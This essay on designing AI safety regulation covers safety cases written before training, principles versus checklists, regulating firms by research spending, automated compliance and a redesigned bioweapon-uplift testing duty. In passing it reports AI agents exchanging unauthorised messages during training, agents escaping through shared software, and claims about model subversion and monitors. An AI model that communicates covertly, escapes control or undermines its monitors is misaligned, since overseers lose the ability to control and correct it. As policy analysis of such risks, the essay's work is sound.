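A safety case requires a developer to explain why its test results, taken together, show that its model is safe. A developer can complete every test on a list without giving that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training runs. Requiring one before training makes sense because OpenAI's agents had started exchanging unauthorised messages during training.

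Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a safety case written before training would have to rely on the behaviour of earlier models, the isolation of the training environment, monitoring, and a list of events that would make the developer stop training. The developer could update the case as training produced evidence.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer should be able to claim about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

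- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests found no tendency towards it
- no model attempted it during internal use
- monitors would detect reasoning about it

This standard is hard to meet. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the four claims, and its doubts about them were unrelated, it would be only 66% sure that all of them were true.

The Nimrod showed what can go wrong when the people writing a safety case already believe the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent, so reviewers have little experience of what a good one looks like. A developer can also rescue a weak case by changing what it relies on. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its good behaviour as the main safeguard. That may have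 been reasonable, but weaker monitoring also makes it harder to check that the model is behaving well.

A regulator could make developers state in advance what finding would refute each claim, then pay an outside team to look for it. Leveson applies the same idea in proposing that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe.

### Principles or a checklist?

Each of these designs could take the form of a broad principle or a detailed rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a specified protocol. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

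Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. This advice assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

It also depends on close supervision, which a weak regulator can't provide. An official with little technical training can find out whether supposedly isolated agents share a password, but would probably lose an argument with a developer's experts about whether the isolation was "adequate". A weak regulator may well do better with a detailed checklist than with a principle, because the principle leaves the developer to judge itself. New York City's experience offers some support for this. Its regulator overlooked problems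 even when the law specified the numbers to publish, so it would probably have done worse with a general duty to use fair software.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a detailed rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is most worthwhile for situations that come up often. Developers run tests constantly, which favours detailed rules about passwords, internet access and when to stop a run. Decisions to release a new kind of model are rare and differ from one another, so a general principle makes more sense, provided someone competent reviews each decision.

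The checklist would still need frequent revision, but a regulator that can't supervise developers closely may not notice when an item has become useless, as OFHEO's neglected stress test suggests.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the computing threshold in most AI laws is an increasingly poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, partly because it used more computing power to reason when answering questions. The threshold is also hard to apply. For example, it isn't obvious whether a developer should count a failed training run that it had to restart.

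They would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. The duties would cover everything a company does at the frontier, including how it vets employees and protects its algorithms. The company would have to report regularly on new capabilities in any of its models, so it couldn't avoid a report by calling a major new model an update.

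This would suit incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents escaped through software that many of OpenAI's systems shared. A duty to secure that software would apply whichever model the agents ran on, even if OpenAI never released that model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property in its model. Such a law would give developers a reason not to look, as in Coglianese and Lazer's example.

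A company could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Their proposal also doesn't specify what the regulated companies must do. A company could satisfy a company-wide duty to publish a policy without becoming safer, just as easily as it could satisfy a duty to publish one for each model.

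### If AI does the paperwork

AI may soon make compliance much cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will be able to run safety tests, look for security flaws, write reports and correspond with regulators. These systems couldn't guard a data centre or shorten a mandatory six-month wait. The paper cites an estimate that regulatory tasks account for 1.34% of the average firm's labour costs. But crowding out depends on whose time these tasks take, and at an AI developer they may take the time of a few safety researchers.

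If AI writes the reports, those researchers can do more safety work. In the multitask model, k would fall towards zero and documents would displace less undocumented effort. But relying on AI could also reduce safety, because an engineer who only approves an AI-written hazard analysis may learn very little from it.

When reports are easy to produce, the regulator also learns less from them. Today, a long and detailed analysis at least suggests that somebody spent weeks thinking about the problem. If a careless developer can produce 500 convincing pages in an afternoon, the regulator has less reason to trust a long report, and also has more to read. The regulator could use AI to read the reports, but METR's investigators found that AI agents were often unreliable at reading transcripts.

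Automation therefore looks more promising for tests and monitoring than for written arguments. An automated attack on a model can find a flaw, and a monitor can stop a dangerous run. Automating the written safety argument mainly helps a developer that already has accurate findings to report.

The paper also suggests that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Its sample bill would fine anyone who exported, without authorisation, a model that makes an untrained person at least 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or that halves the cost. The law would take effect only once an automated test could identify such models for $10,000 or less, with error rates of at most 1%. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, somebody would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss. Nobody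 has 300 such models, so the law might never take effect, or the danger might arrive before it does. The paper acknowledges the risk of acting too late.

Another suggestion is that proper use of an approved compliance tool could count as conclusive proof of reasonable care. Developers that misled the tool would lose this protection, but those that used it properly would have a complete compliance defence against negligence claims, even for dangers the tool missed.

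### One duty, written twice

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. It could write this requirement as a checklist item or combine several of the designs above.

| | Checklist | Redesigned duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, for all their advanced models |
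| When? | Before release | At set points in training, before wide internal use and before release |
| Who runs the test? | The developer or a contractor it chooses | An evaluator whom the regulator assigns and pays from a common fund |
| What does the test measure? | Any biological knowledge or skill | How much the model helps beginners with harmless tasks that require similar skills |
| How do refusals count? | As the developer prefers | As successes, unless the evaluator can test a version that doesn't refuse |
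| What happens after a bad result? | The developer records it | The developer must stop until an outside reviewer accepts its safeguards |
| Who sees the results? | The public sees a summary | The regulator sees every attempt, and the evaluator can publish its conclusions |

A developer could satisfy the checklist by running a short quiz, counting refusals as failures and filing the result. The redesigned duty would require it to let outsiders look for the danger and to change its plans if they found it. Complying with the published duty wouldn't protect the developer from lawsuits, and employees could speak to the evaluator without fear of being fired.

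The redesigned test would be slow and expensive. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a task with the internet alone and 15% do so with the internet and the model. A trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. About 95 people per group would be enough for an easier task on which the success rate rises from 40% to 60%, but that task may reveal less about the ability to make a weapon. Anthropic has already found that better models appear before such trials finish, so the regulator would also need a quick test that errs on the side of caution.

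The new duty could itself displace safety work. Few people can design these trials, and evaluators might hire them away from developers' safety teams. The duty also requires a regulator that can choose a sensible danger limit and recognise inadequate safeguards. A weaker regulator could start with checks that don't require a biologist: who ran the test and when, how they counted refusals, and whether they set the limit before they saw the result.
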